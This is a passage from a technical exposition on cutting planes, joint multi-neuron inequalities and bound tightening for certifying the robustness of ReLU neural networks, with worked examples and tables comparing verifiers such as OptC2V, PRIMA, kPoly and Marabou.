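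None of these scores measures how far a cut will move the bound. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) demonstrates this with a tiny mixed-integer program, which is equivalent to minimising y subject to x + y = 1.5, where y ≥ 0 and x is a nonnegative whole number. The minimum is 0.5, at x = 1, but the linear relaxation gives 0, at x = 1.5. Two valid cuts compare as follows:

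| Cut | Efficacy | Objective parallelism | Bound after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 + y ≥ 1 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| x/3 + 2y ≥ 1 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.3 |

The second cut has the higher score on both measures, but the first closes the whole gap. A verifier could solve a linear program for each candidate to measure its effect directly, but with hundreds of candidates per round this would take far longer than adding them all. Recent work instead tries to learn which cuts to add. For example, *Beyond Local Selection* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a selection policy on information from the whole search tree, and reports better results than methods that look at a single node.

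### Keeping cuts or dropping them

A cut is *slack* if the new solution satisfies it as a strict inequality. Dropping a slack cut leaves the current optimum unchanged and makes the next program smaller. A later solution may violate the dropped cut, in which case separation will find it again. To avoid adding and dropping the same cuts forever, the verifier can drop slack cuts only after rounds in which the bound has strictly improved.

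Cuts remain valid when the objective changes, so a verifier could carry them over from one neuron to the next. OptC2V starts over for each bound, which keeps the programs small but means finding some inequalities many times. A cut that helps to maximise one neuron's pre-activation may well be slack when the verifier minimises another's.

### When to stop

The loop ends naturally when a round of separation finds no violated inequality, but a verifier can often stop sooner. It can stop working on the margin once the lower bound is positive, and on a hidden neuron once u ≤ 0. Proving l ≥ 0 also makes the neuron stable, but a smaller u may still be useful because it limits the inputs of the next layer. OptC2V uses none of these shortcuts and always computes every bound.

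If the bound reaches neither target, the verifier can stop after a set number of rounds, after a set time, or when the last round improved the bound too little. The next round might still improve a stalled bound, but stopping early is always safe.

### Cuts and bounds in a network with four ReLUs

An example from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues is small enough to run the loop by hand. The network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and four ReLUs:

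- y₁ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + 1)
- y₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 0.5)
- y₃ = max(0, y₂ + 1)
- y₄ = max(0, −1.5y₁ + y₂ + 0.5)

The task is to find an upper bound on the output, y₃ + y₄, so a smaller bound is better, unlike with a margin.

Interval arithmetic gives pre-activation ranges of −1 to 3, −0.5 to 1.5, 1 to 2.5 and −4 to 2. The third neuron is always on, so y₃ = y₂ + 1 and the output is y₂ + y₄ + 1. Its interval upper bound is 1.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5.

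In the triangle program, the upper inequalities for the second and fourth neurons are

y₂ ≤ 0.75 − 0.75x₁

y₄ ≤ 1.5 − y₁/2 + y₂/3

The optimal solution has x = (−1, −1), y₁ = 1, y₂ = 1.5 and y₄ = 1.5, which gives a bound of 4. At this input the real network has y₄ = 0.5 and an output of 3.

Separation finds nothing in the first layer, because y₁ and y₂ already have their true values. The fourth neuron has the weights and input ranges of the earlier example with p = −1.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, with y₁ and y₂ now in the place of the inputs. Its most violated inequality is y₄ ≤ 2 − (2/3)y₁, which limits y₄ to 4/3 at this point. With this cut, together with the inequality for y₂ above and y₁ ≥ −x₁ + x₂ + 1,

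y₂ + y₄ + 1 ≤ 37/12 − x₁/12 − (2/3)x₂

The right side is largest at x = (−1, −1), where it equals 23/6, or about 3.83. The solution of the new program attains this value with y₁ = 1, y₂ = 1.5 and y₄ = 4/3. A second round finds no violated single-neuron inequality, so the loop stops with a bound of 23/6, although the true maximum is 3.

Most of the remaining error comes from the bounds on the fourth neuron. Interval arithmetic allows its pre-activation to reach 2, which would need y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1.5 at the same input. But y₂ = 1.5 requires x₁ = −1, and y₁ is then at least 1. Two linear programs over the triangles of the first layer take this into account and reduce the range from [−4, 2] to [−2.5, 1.25]. The fourth neuron's upper inequality becomes

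y₄ ≤ 1 − y₁/2 + y₂/3

which is parallel to the old one and lower by 0.5. The triangle program now gives 3.5 without any cuts. Its solution has y₄ = 1, while the earlier cut allows 4/3, so the cut has no effect and separation finds no other.

Suppose a margin were 3.7 minus this output, so that its true minimum was 0.7. With interval bounds and cuts, the lower bound on the margin would be about −0.13, which is too low to certify the input. Tightening the interval bounds first would raise the lower bound to 0.2 and certify the input.

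A verifier should therefore tighten l and u before it looks for cuts. Tighter bounds shrink both the triangle and the box of inputs from which the next layer's cuts are built. Inequalities built from the old bounds stay valid but may be weaker than necessary. OptC2V avoids this by working layer by layer, and it would also end at 3.5 on this network.

### How much bound tightening achieves

Computing l and u with linear programs is called *optimisation-based bound tightening*. It is still a standard baseline, for example in *DCEmbed* (2026). Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* that the constants from interval arithmetic may grow exponentially with the layer number, so the benefit of tightening should grow with depth.

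*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement, though for a different task: using Gurobi to minimise the outputs of 1,080 networks trained to imitate three functions of two variables. Compared with interval arithmetic, linear programs reduced the average distance between l and u by a factor of 0.54 (a geometric mean over the networks) and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds, its time fell by a factor of 0.57, but the number of problems it solved within five minutes hardly changed. In one network with ten hidden layers, the last layer's constants shrank by about two orders of magnitude, though they still grew exponentially with depth. These networks have two inputs and large input regions, so the figures may not apply to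 small boxes around images.

*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) examines whether computing each bound with a mixed-integer program instead of a linear program is worth the extra time. Across 96 MNIST classifiers, the linear-programming bounds were mostly close to the mixed-integer ones and took much less time to compute. The gap between the bounds grew exponentially from layer to layer, and in the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the linear-programming bound was twice as large as the mixed-integer one.

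Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in verification problems with a one-hour limit. Mixed-integer bounds allowed the most problems to be solved to optimality, but linear-programming bounds brought more problems to within 1% of it. For shallow networks, even a bound cruder than interval arithmetic did about as well as the tighter ones, while the deepest networks did best with mixed-integer bounds. The hour did not include the time spent computing the bounds, so those that are slower to compute look better than they would in practice. Badilla and colleagues recommend linear programs as a rule of thumb, and suggest a hybrid with crude bounds in the first layers and mixed-integer bounds in the deepest.

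In the four-ReLU network, a mixed-integer bound lowers the upper limit on the fourth pre-activation from 1.25 to its true maximum of 1. With the exact range [−2.5, 1], the triangle program gives about 3.36 instead of 3.5. This is still above 3 because exact bounds on each neuron do not remove the triangle relaxation's own error.

A newer compromise is to keep only a few indicators as integers in each program and relax the other ReLUs. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) bound every neuron with such a *partial* mixed-integer program. They solve one linear program and use its solution to estimate which ReLUs contribute most to the error, much as separation uses the solution to choose cuts. For the same accuracy, this needs about a sixth as many integer variables as an earlier rule based on the weights.

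Their verifier first runs α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, for a short time and uses the partial programs only on images that remain undecided. On six networks not trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN alone left 20% to 58% of the images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The combination left 8% to 15% undecided and took 46 to 420 seconds per image on average. Giving α,β-CROWN more time helped much less. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, raising its limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of certified images from 33% to 40%, although attack results showed that up to 90% could be robust. The combination achieved its gain without any cuts, so any test of cutting planes needs a baseline with well-tightened bounds.

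### What three rounds of cuts achieved in 2020

The OptC2V experiments have such a baseline. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared OptC2V with a plain LP method like the best triangle program of Salman and colleagues. Both methods solve linear programs for every neuron's bounds, but only OptC2V adds cuts, so any difference between their results is due to the cuts.

The experiments used seven networks and the first 1,000 test images for each, leaving out misclassified ones. Four of the networks are fully connected, and the second number in their names is the width of the hidden layers. The other three are convolutional. Attacks with up to 100 random starts per image gave an upper limit on the number of robust images. Times are per-image averages with Gurobi 8.1.

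| Network | ε | Certified, LP | Certified, OptC2V | Upper limit from attacks | Seconds, LP | Seconds, OptC2V | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 0.026 | 201 | 429 | 842 | 50.5 | 136.7 | 2.7 |
| MNIST 9x100 | 0.026 | 223 | 384 | 820 | 385.6 | 759.4 | 2.0 |
| MNIST 6x200 | 0.015 | 344 | 601 | 901 | 218.2 | 402.8 | 1.8 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 0.015 | 307 | 528 | 911 | 2,824.7 | 3,450.7 | 1.2 |
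| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 242 | 436 | 746 | 23.1 | 55.4 | 2.4 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 743 | 771 | 831 | 24.9 | 102.0 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 373 | 398 | 482 | 38.1 | 104.8 | 2.8 |

On the first five networks, which had ordinary training, OptC2V certified 1.7 to 2.1 times as many images as the plain LP. So cuts can still help a lot after tightening in larger networks, even though tightening made the cut unnecessary in the four-ReLU network.

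The gains on the last two networks were smaller, at 28 and 25 images. Both networks had been trained for robustness, and the plain LP had already certified most of the images that survived the attacks. The networks differ much less in the share of the remaining surviving images that OptC2V certified, which was 32% on ConvBig and 23% on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 27% to 46% on the other five. These shares are minimums, since some of the images that survived the attacks may not be robust.

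The paper reports a running time of roughly 1.2 to 2.7 times that of the plain LP, but its figures for ConvBig give a ratio of 4.1. Three rounds mean up to four solves instead of one, so the ratio would be about 4 if every solve took equally long. The lower ratios on the other networks fit the observation that solves after the first are generally faster because they start from the previous basis.

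Even without cuts, the method was slow on deep networks. On 9x200, the plain LP took 47 minutes per image and OptC2V took just under 58, so the cuts accounted for less than a fifth of its running time. Processing each layer in parallel, selecting cuts and stopping early would all have saved time.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also trained 16 randomly initialised networks for each of three MNIST architectures. OptC2V performed well across them at several values of ε, so the results do not depend on a single training run. On the convolutional networks, however, the LP-based methods treated very small weights as zero and so solved a slightly different problem.

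Cuts help in two ways. They tighten the final program for the margin, and they tighten l and u for hidden neurons, which improves every triangle and cut in later layers. Using cuts only for the margin would take far fewer rounds, but the experiment does not measure the two effects separately, so the table does not show how many of the extra certificates would remain.

### Cuts inside a mixed-integer solver

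In 2018, Anderson and colleagues tested the version of the family with the indicator z in exact verification. They let Gurobi branch on the indicators but switched off its cut generation and supplied cuts from their own separation algorithm. Gurobi controlled when the algorithm ran and how its cuts were managed.

The first tests used a small convolutional MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, ε = 0.1 and 100 pairs, each consisting of an image and a rival class. In the journal version, Anderson and colleagues added a second network with the same architecture, trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty that favours small weights. The table gives shifted geometric means of the solving times in seconds, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The extended formulation is the older ideal model that includes copies of every input of every neuron.

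| Method | Ordinary training | L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with single-neuron cuts | 174 | 9 |
| Extended formulation | 890 | 1,120 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 435 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 | 1,646 |

Gurobi ran 7 times as fast with the single-neuron cuts as with its own cuts on the first network, and 47 times as fast on the second. The first ratio probably understates the difference, because Gurobi with its own cuts reached the time limit on 79 of the 100 problems. Regularisation helped partly by making neurons stable. The bounds fixed the sign of 73.1% of the ReLUs in the regularised second network, compared with 27.8% in the first. With cuts, Gurobi solved every problem on the second network in under two minutes. That network's test accuracy was no lower than the first's (98.0% compared with 97.2%).

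For a larger network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, Anderson and colleagues examined only the bound at the root, before any branching, and did not attempt exact solutions. They used ε = 10/256. The bound is an upper limit on the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, so it must be negative to certify robustness.

Without cuts, the average bound was 302 after 3 seconds. A few rounds of single-neuron cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds, an improvement of about 15%. Gurobi's own general-purpose cuts lowered it to 247, an improvement of 18%, but took 613 seconds, about 75 times as long. With a 15-second limit, Gurobi's cuts improved the bound by less than 4%.

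But a bound of 255 is still very far from negative. More rounds might have helped, since separation was still finding violated inequalities when they ended, but even Gurobi's much longer run had removed less than a fifth of the distance to zero.

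## Inequalities that involve several neurons

The single-neuron inequalities describe one neuron over a box completely, so closing more of the gap takes inequalities that link neurons. A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs shows what is missing:

- y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The task is to maximise y₁ + y₂ − x₁. This function is convex in x, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. It equals 1 at all four corners, so the true maximum is 1.

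Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, and the triangles' upper inequalities are y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. They add up to y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, so the triangle program gives 2, for example at x = (0, 0) with y₁ = y₂ = 1. The single-neuron family contributes y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1, y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1, y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. The same point satisfies all four, so the maximum stays at 2. But the corner argument also proves that

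y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

is valid. The point violates it by 1, and adding it brings the program's maximum down to the true value.

As in the maximum-cut example, the relaxation averages the first neuron's outputs over the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second neuron's outputs over (1, −1) and (−1, 1). *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) describes this as using a separate worst-case perturbation for each neuron, although the real network receives only one.

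### Convex hulls of small groups

Joint inequalities can come from the convex hull of a few neurons in the same layer. Singh and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019 with a method called k-ReLU or kPoly. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made it faster and extended it to other activation functions. Both methods use the pre-activations and post-activations of k neurons but not the layer's inputs.

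In the example, p₁ + p₂ = 2x₁ and p₁ − p₂ = 2x₂, so the box of inputs becomes the diamond |p₁| + |p₂| ≤ 2. The signs of p₁ and p₂ divide the diamond into four triangles. Both ReLUs are linear on each triangle, so the joint hull is the hull of the triangles' corners together with their outputs. There are five such points (p₁, p₂, y₁, y₂):

- (0, 0, 0, 0)
- (2, 0, 2, 0)
- (−2, 0, 0, 0)
- (0, 2, 0, 2)
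- (0, −2, 0, 0)

Five inequalities describe their hull. Four are the lower boundaries of the two ReLUs, and the fifth is the earlier joint inequality, 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ p₁ + p₂ + 2. This inequality implies both of the triangles' upper inequalities, which makes them redundant in the program.

For a whole layer, PRIMA proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the layer into sets of, say, 50 or 100 neurons, and within each set choose groups of k neurons that overlap only to a limited extent.
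2. For each group, bound every sum of pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, which enclose the group's possible pre-activations in a generalised octahedron.
3. Split the octahedron by the signs of the pre-activations, add the outputs, and compute the hull of the pieces.
4. Add the inequalities from all groups to the linear program.

PRIMA does no separation. It adds the inequalities before it knows whether the program's solution violates them, so the choice of groups matters a great deal. The cost of larger groups rises quickly, as these figures for a layer of 100 unstable neurons show:

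| Group size k | Possible groups | Octahedron inequalities | Sign patterns | Dimension of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 80 | 16 | 8 |

kPoly computes each hull exactly, in time that can grow exponentially with the dimension. Müller and colleagues report that the standard computation takes several minutes for a single group of four ReLUs. PRIMA needs less than 50 milliseconds because it adds one output variable at a time, which keeps most of the work in lower dimensions, and because it approximates the hulls. The approximation can only make a hull too large, so the inequalities remain valid. Even so, Müller and colleagues found that many small groups worked better than fewer large ones, and they used k = 3 in all their experiments.

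Inequalities that involve only two neurons at a time can be too weak to certify a network. In the false solution for the three-node maximum-cut network, every post-activation is 1/2. For any two of the six neurons, some pair of opposite corners of the input box gives each neuron the outputs 1 and 0, which average to 1/2. The joint hull of every pair therefore contains the false solution, and the bound on the total stays at 3. The three neurons with pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁ cannot all average 1/2, because their pre-activations sum to zero and none exceeds 1 in absolute value, so their outputs sum to at most 1. The same limit holds for the other three neurons, so inequalities over groups of three prove the true maximum of 2 and certify the network, which no single-neuron inequality could do.

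Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with kPoly and with OptC2V on most of the networks from the OptC2V experiments. The table gives the number of images certified among the first 1,000 and the average seconds per image. (Their names for the fully connected networks are 5x100, 8x100 and so on, since the old names count one hidden layer too many.)

| Network | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Seconds, kPoly | Seconds, PRIMA |
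|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 441 | 429 | 510 | 307 | 159 |
| MNIST 9x100 | 369 | 384 | 428 | 171 | 301 |
| MNIST 6x200 | 574 | 601 | 690 | 187 | 224 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 506 | 528 | 624 | 464 | 395 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 736 | 771 | 775 | 40 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 399 | 398 | 446 | 86 | 13 |

PRIMA certified the most images on every network. On the four networks with ordinary training, it certified 44 to 96 more than the next-best method. Joint inequalities may not account for the whole difference, because PRIMA also uses other techniques. On fully connected networks, it tightens the bounds l and u with linear programs, and with mixed-integer programs in the second ReLU layer. On convolutional networks, it keeps the indicators of some neurons in late layers as integers. Liao and colleagues obtained large gains from partial mixed-integer programs without any cuts. The comparison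 with kPoly is the fairer of the two, because kPoly and PRIMA had similar set-ups.

### Joint inequalities for only a few neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) generates joint inequalities for only two or three neurons at a time. Its method for choosing neurons borrows from branching rules, which are designed to find the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bounds most. The method scores each unstable neuron by estimating the output's range with the neuron fixed in each of its states. It then picks the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

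For these neurons the method fixes the left side of each inequality in advance and computes only the constant on the right. In the opening example, one candidate is

y₁ − p₁/2 + y₂ − p₂/2 ≤ d

where 1/2 is the slope of the triangles' upper inequalities. The triangles alone prove this with d = 2. The method then treats each combination of on and off states separately:

- With both neurons on, the left side is (p₁ + p₂)/2 = x₁.
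- With both off, it is −x₁.
- With only the first on, it is (p₁ − p₂)/2 = x₂.
- With only the second on, it is −x₂.

None of these exceeds 1, so the inequality holds with d = 1. Since p₁ + p₂ = 2x₁, this is again y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. In larger networks, the method bounds each case by dual optimisation and keeps the weakest bound, which is valid in every case.

Each neuron's coefficient can be −1, 0 or 1, and at least two must be nonzero. This gives 4 patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

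The method was added to Marabou, an existing verifier, and ran once before branching began. On 344 robustness queries for six MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query, Marabou solved 301 with the new inequalities and 202 without them. A variant that generated joint inequalities for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because it took too long.

The advantage varied by network. One network with eight layers of leaky ReLUs accounted for 65 of the 99 additional queries. On a network with bilinear and softmax layers, the all-neuron variant did better, solving all 36 queries while partial relaxation solved 29. None of the six networks used only ordinary ReLUs. The experiment also does not compare partial relaxation with PRIMA, because the all-neuron variant was Shmuel and Katz's own.

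### Dependencies between on and off states

Joint inequalities can also come from logic. Sometimes the state of one ReLU determines the state of another, and a linear inequality in the two indicators can express this. There are four cases, counting a ReLU with p = 0 as off:

| Dependency | Inequality |
|---|---|
| If neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is on | z₁ ≤ z₂ |
| If neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is off | z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 |
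| If neuron 1 is off, neuron 2 is on | z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1 |
| If neuron 1 is off, neuron 2 is off | z₂ ≤ z₁ |

Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues proposed cuts based on dependencies between neurons in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020), the paper behind the verifier Venus. A mixed-integer solver then solves the program with these cuts added.

For example, let y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1.5), with inputs between −1 and 1. The pre-activations add up to 2x₁ − 3, which is at most −1, so at most one can be positive, which gives the cut z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. Each pre-activation has bounds l = −3.5 and u = 0.5. At x = (1, 0), the relaxation allows y₁ = y₂ = 0.375 with z₁ = z₂ = 0.75, so y₁ + y₂ can reach 0.75. The cut excludes this point. Together with y₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ and y₂ ≤ 0.5z₂, it limits y₁ + y₂ to 0.5, its true maximum.

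Other cuts sometimes give the same bound as a dependency cut. In this example, the single-neuron inequalities y₁ ≤ (x₂ + 1)/4 and y₂ ≤ (1 − x₂)/4 also limit the sum to 0.5. But the dependency cut contains only two variables, however many inputs the neurons have, and the two neurons can be in different layers. It also helps with branching, because once the solver fixes the first neuron on, the second must be off and needs no split.

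### Rounding cuts from mixed-integer solvers

General-purpose solvers derive cuts without knowing that the program describes a neural network. Their main tool is rounding. In the last example, y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≤ p₁ + 3.5(1 − z₁) together imply 3.5z₁ ≤ p₁ + 3.5. Adding the same inequality for the second neuron gives

3.5(z₁ + z₂) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + 7 ≤ 6

so z₁ + z₂ ≤ 12/7, or about 1.71. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1. This is a *Chvátal–Gomory cut*, and it is the same inequality as the dependency cut.

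Most rows of the program also contain continuous variables, which the solver cannot simply round. *Mixed-integer rounding* handles them. Suppose that n ≤ β + q, where n must be a whole number, β is a constant and q is a continuous quantity that is never negative. If φ is the fractional part of β, then

n ≤ ⌊β⌋ + q/(1 − φ)

where ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down. If n is at most ⌊β⌋, this holds because q is not negative. If n is larger, the original inequality already forces q to be at least n − β, and this is enough.

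The earlier unit-square neuron, y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), provides a small row, with its false point x = (1, 0), y = 0.25, z = 0.5. Let r and s be the slack in the two upper inequalities:

- r = 0.5z − y
- s = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5z − y

Neither can be negative. Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

z = (x₁ + x₂ + r − s)/2 ≤ 1/2 + (x₂ + r)/2

because x₁ ≤ 1 and s ≥ 0. The rounding rule applies with n = z, β = 1/2 and q = (x₂ + r)/2, and yields z ≤ x₂ + r. This is easy to check directly. With z = 0 there is nothing to prove, and with z = 1 the row requires x₂ + r ≥ 1. Substituting for r gives

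y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z

which is one of the single-neuron inequalities of Anderson and colleagues. One step of rounding has therefore found a cut that they derived from the structure of the ReLU.

It is also a *Gomory cut*, a rounding cut whose row comes from the basis of the current solution. x₂, r, s and 1 − x₁ are all zero at the false point, so the row reduces to z = 1/2 there, while the cut requires z ≤ 0. A Gomory cut always excludes the solution that produced it, so the solver needs no separate search for a violated cut. Mixed-integer rounding can use any combination of the program's constraints, including constraints from different layers.

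### What a solver's cuts look like

Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts that the commercial solver CPLEX generates for image classifiers. They used CPLEX because Gurobi does not export its cuts, and they switched off CPLEX's branching. The oval21 test set has 30 CIFAR-10 images, each with nine rival classes. After they removed the image-class pairs that fast bound propagation could certify, 39 hard pairs remained.

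CPLEX generated between 318 and 4,162 cuts per pair, with an average of 1,683. Before any branching, the average lower bound on the margin was −2.54 without cuts. The cuts raised it by 0.51 on average, about a fifth of the average distance to zero, with a range from 0.04 to 1.54. They certified 4 of the 39 hard pairs without branching. Zhang and colleagues computed these bounds with GCP-CROWN, a form of bound propagation that accepts arbitrary cuts, so the gain also depends on how well GCP-CROWN uses the cuts.

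The table shows which variables appear in the 65,647 cuts.

| Property of the cut | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contains at least one indicator | 65,647 | 100% |
| Spans several layers | 65,301 | 99.5% |
| Contains a network input | 65,197 | 99.3% |
| Contains a post-activation | 51,617 | 78.6% |
| Contains a pre-activation | 23,600 | 35.9% |

Hardly any of these cuts could have come from kPoly or PRIMA, which work within one layer and use no indicators. Zhang and colleagues conclude that single-layer cuts are not optimal in general. The counts are only indirect evidence for this, since they show which cuts CPLEX produces, not which ones tighten the bound. A better test would add the single-layer and multi-layer cuts separately and compare the bounds.

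### What relaxations can and cannot express

Even the best inequalities of a given kind may be too weak for some networks. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* calls a relaxation *precise* for a network if its lower and upper bounds equal the true minimum and maximum of the output on every box of inputs in the network's domain. For every continuous piecewise linear function of one input that is convex or monotone, some finite ReLU network represents the function and has a precise triangle relaxation. Joint inequalities for several neurons extend this result to all continuous piecewise linear functions of one input, and the network needs only one hidden layer.

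With two inputs, the triangle relaxation is imprecise even for very simple functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) has a precise triangle relaxation.

The usual network for max(x₁, x₂) computes x₂ + y, where y = max(0, x₁ − x₂). On inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle program gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. The single-neuron inequality y ≤ 1 − x₂ closes this gap, since it gives x₂ + y ≤ 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, count such inequalities as multi-neuron because they use several of the layer's inputs. "Single-neuron" in these theorems therefore means the triangle or something weaker, and the theorem about max(x₁, x₂) does not apply to the family of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. kPoly gives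 1.5 here for every group size, because the network has only one unstable neuron and kPoly has nothing to group it with. In the opening example, however, kPoly finds the joint cut and the single-neuron family does not.

Mao and colleagues also ask whether stronger relaxations can always be exact. They first consider the best possible *layerwise* relaxation, which takes the exact convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs, using all neurons in the layer at once, but has no inequality that links non-adjacent layers. Their answer is no, and a small network shows why. Its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and its first hidden layer computes

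- y₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- y₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The remaining layers use four more ReLUs to output |y₁ − 1| + |y₂ − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), so its hull contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. But the first layer never produces (1, 1), because when both neurons are on, y₁ + y₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The true minimum of the output is 1. Inequalities for later layers cannot remove (1, 1), because it is a valid input to those layers, so the best layerwise bound is 0.

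For every convex input polytope with more than one point and every number T, there is provably a ReLU network whose true minimum is at least T above the best layerwise lower bound. Likewise, there is one whose true maximum is at least T below the best layerwise upper bound. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the gap this large.

Inequalities across a fixed fraction of the layers do not remove the problem. For any fraction α below 1, there are networks with L layers on which the exact hulls of every αL consecutive layers (rounded down, and at least one) still leave an error of at least T. The proof takes a network like the one above and adds layers that pass their values on unchanged between its two parts, until no block of αL layers spans both. Mao and colleagues call this a *universal convex barrier*. The result is a worst case for padded networks and does not apply at α = 1, where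 the hull covers the whole network and the bound is exact. The theorem also does not limit a solver's cuts, because they may link all the layers, but finding enough of them is as hard as the original problem.

Rewriting the network can also tighten the bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network and every convex input polytope, there is a second network that computes the same function on that polytope, and the best layerwise relaxation of this second network gives the exact minimum and maximum. The second network is the first followed by layers that clip the output to its true range. Building it requires knowing that range, so the theorem does not provide a verification method.

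They contrast this with the impossibility result for the triangle, but that result requires a single network to have exact bounds on every box, while the clipped network only has to work on one polytope. Clipping also helps the triangle on one polytope. If f is the network for max(x₁, x₂) above, then 1 − max(0, 1 − f) computes the same function on inputs between 0 and 1. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the triangle program gives the correct upper bound of 1. Its lower bound of 0 is also correct.

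A last theorem covers branch and bound that continues until its bounds are exact. Under the worst order of splits, the best layerwise relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and it sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The comparison assumes that the single-neuron method closes a case only when every neuron in it is stable. A verifier that needs only a positive lower bound can often stop much earlier, so the theorem does not determine how many cases joint inequalities would save in certification.

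## Computing bounds with cuts but without an LP solver

OptC2V and PRIMA both pass their inequalities to an LP solver, which can take most of an hour per image on a deep network, even without cuts. In the simplex method, each step depends on the one before. The alternative, a barrier method, takes fewer steps, but each requires solving a large system of equations. Neither is easy to run efficiently on a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast when it can do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Zhang and colleagues report that methods based on bound propagation can verify networks, especially large ones, 100 to 1,000 times faster than an off-the-shelf solver.

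The solver also finds the exact optimum of the relaxation, which is more than a certificate needs. The dual problem provides valid lower bounds at every stage of the computation.

### Why any non-negative multiplier gives a bound

Suppose a verifier minimises a margin m(v) over a relaxation R, where v contains all the network's variables, and has a cut a·v ≤ d. It can leave the cut out of the constraints and instead minimise

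m(v) + β(a·v − d)

over R, for some number β ≥ 0. At every point that satisfies the cut, the added term is zero or negative. The minimum of the new expression is therefore no higher than the minimum of m over the points of R that satisfy the cut, so it is a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0. The number β is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and it acts as a price on violating the cut. With β = 0 the cut has no effect, and with the best β the bound equals the optimum of the linear program with the cut. By contrast, a nearly optimal v for the original program proves nothing, because a better one may exist.

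The two-neuron example with the joint cut shows how the bound depends on β. The task was to maximise y₁ + y₂ − x₁, with a true maximum of 1 and a triangle bound of 2, and the cut was y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. For a maximum, the verifier adds β times the slack of the cut:

y₁ + y₂ − x₁ + β(x₁ + 1 − y₁ − y₂) = (1 − β)(y₁ + y₂ − x₁) + β

The triangles' upper inequalities imply that y₁ + y₂ − x₁ is at most 2. Their lower inequalities imply y₁ ≥ p₁/2 and y₂ ≥ p₂/2, which add up to y₁ + y₂ ≥ x₁, so y₁ + y₂ − x₁ is at least 0. For β ≤ 1, the factor 1 − β is not negative, and the upper bound is 2(1 − β) + β = 2 − β. For β > 1, the factor is negative, so the maximum occurs at y₁ + y₂ − x₁ = 0 and the bound is β.

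| β | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |

Every β strictly between 0 and 2 gives a tighter bound than the triangle program, so even a rough guess helps. The best value, β = 1, gives the true maximum. A poor choice such as β = 3 still gives a valid bound, apart from rounding errors, though a useless one.

### FastC2V: one upper inequality per neuron

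Bound propagation is a quick way of choosing multipliers. It keeps only one lower and one upper linear inequality for each unstable neuron, and the sign of the neuron's coefficient determines which of the two it uses. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built their second verifier, FastC2V, on this idea. To find an upper bound, it does the following:

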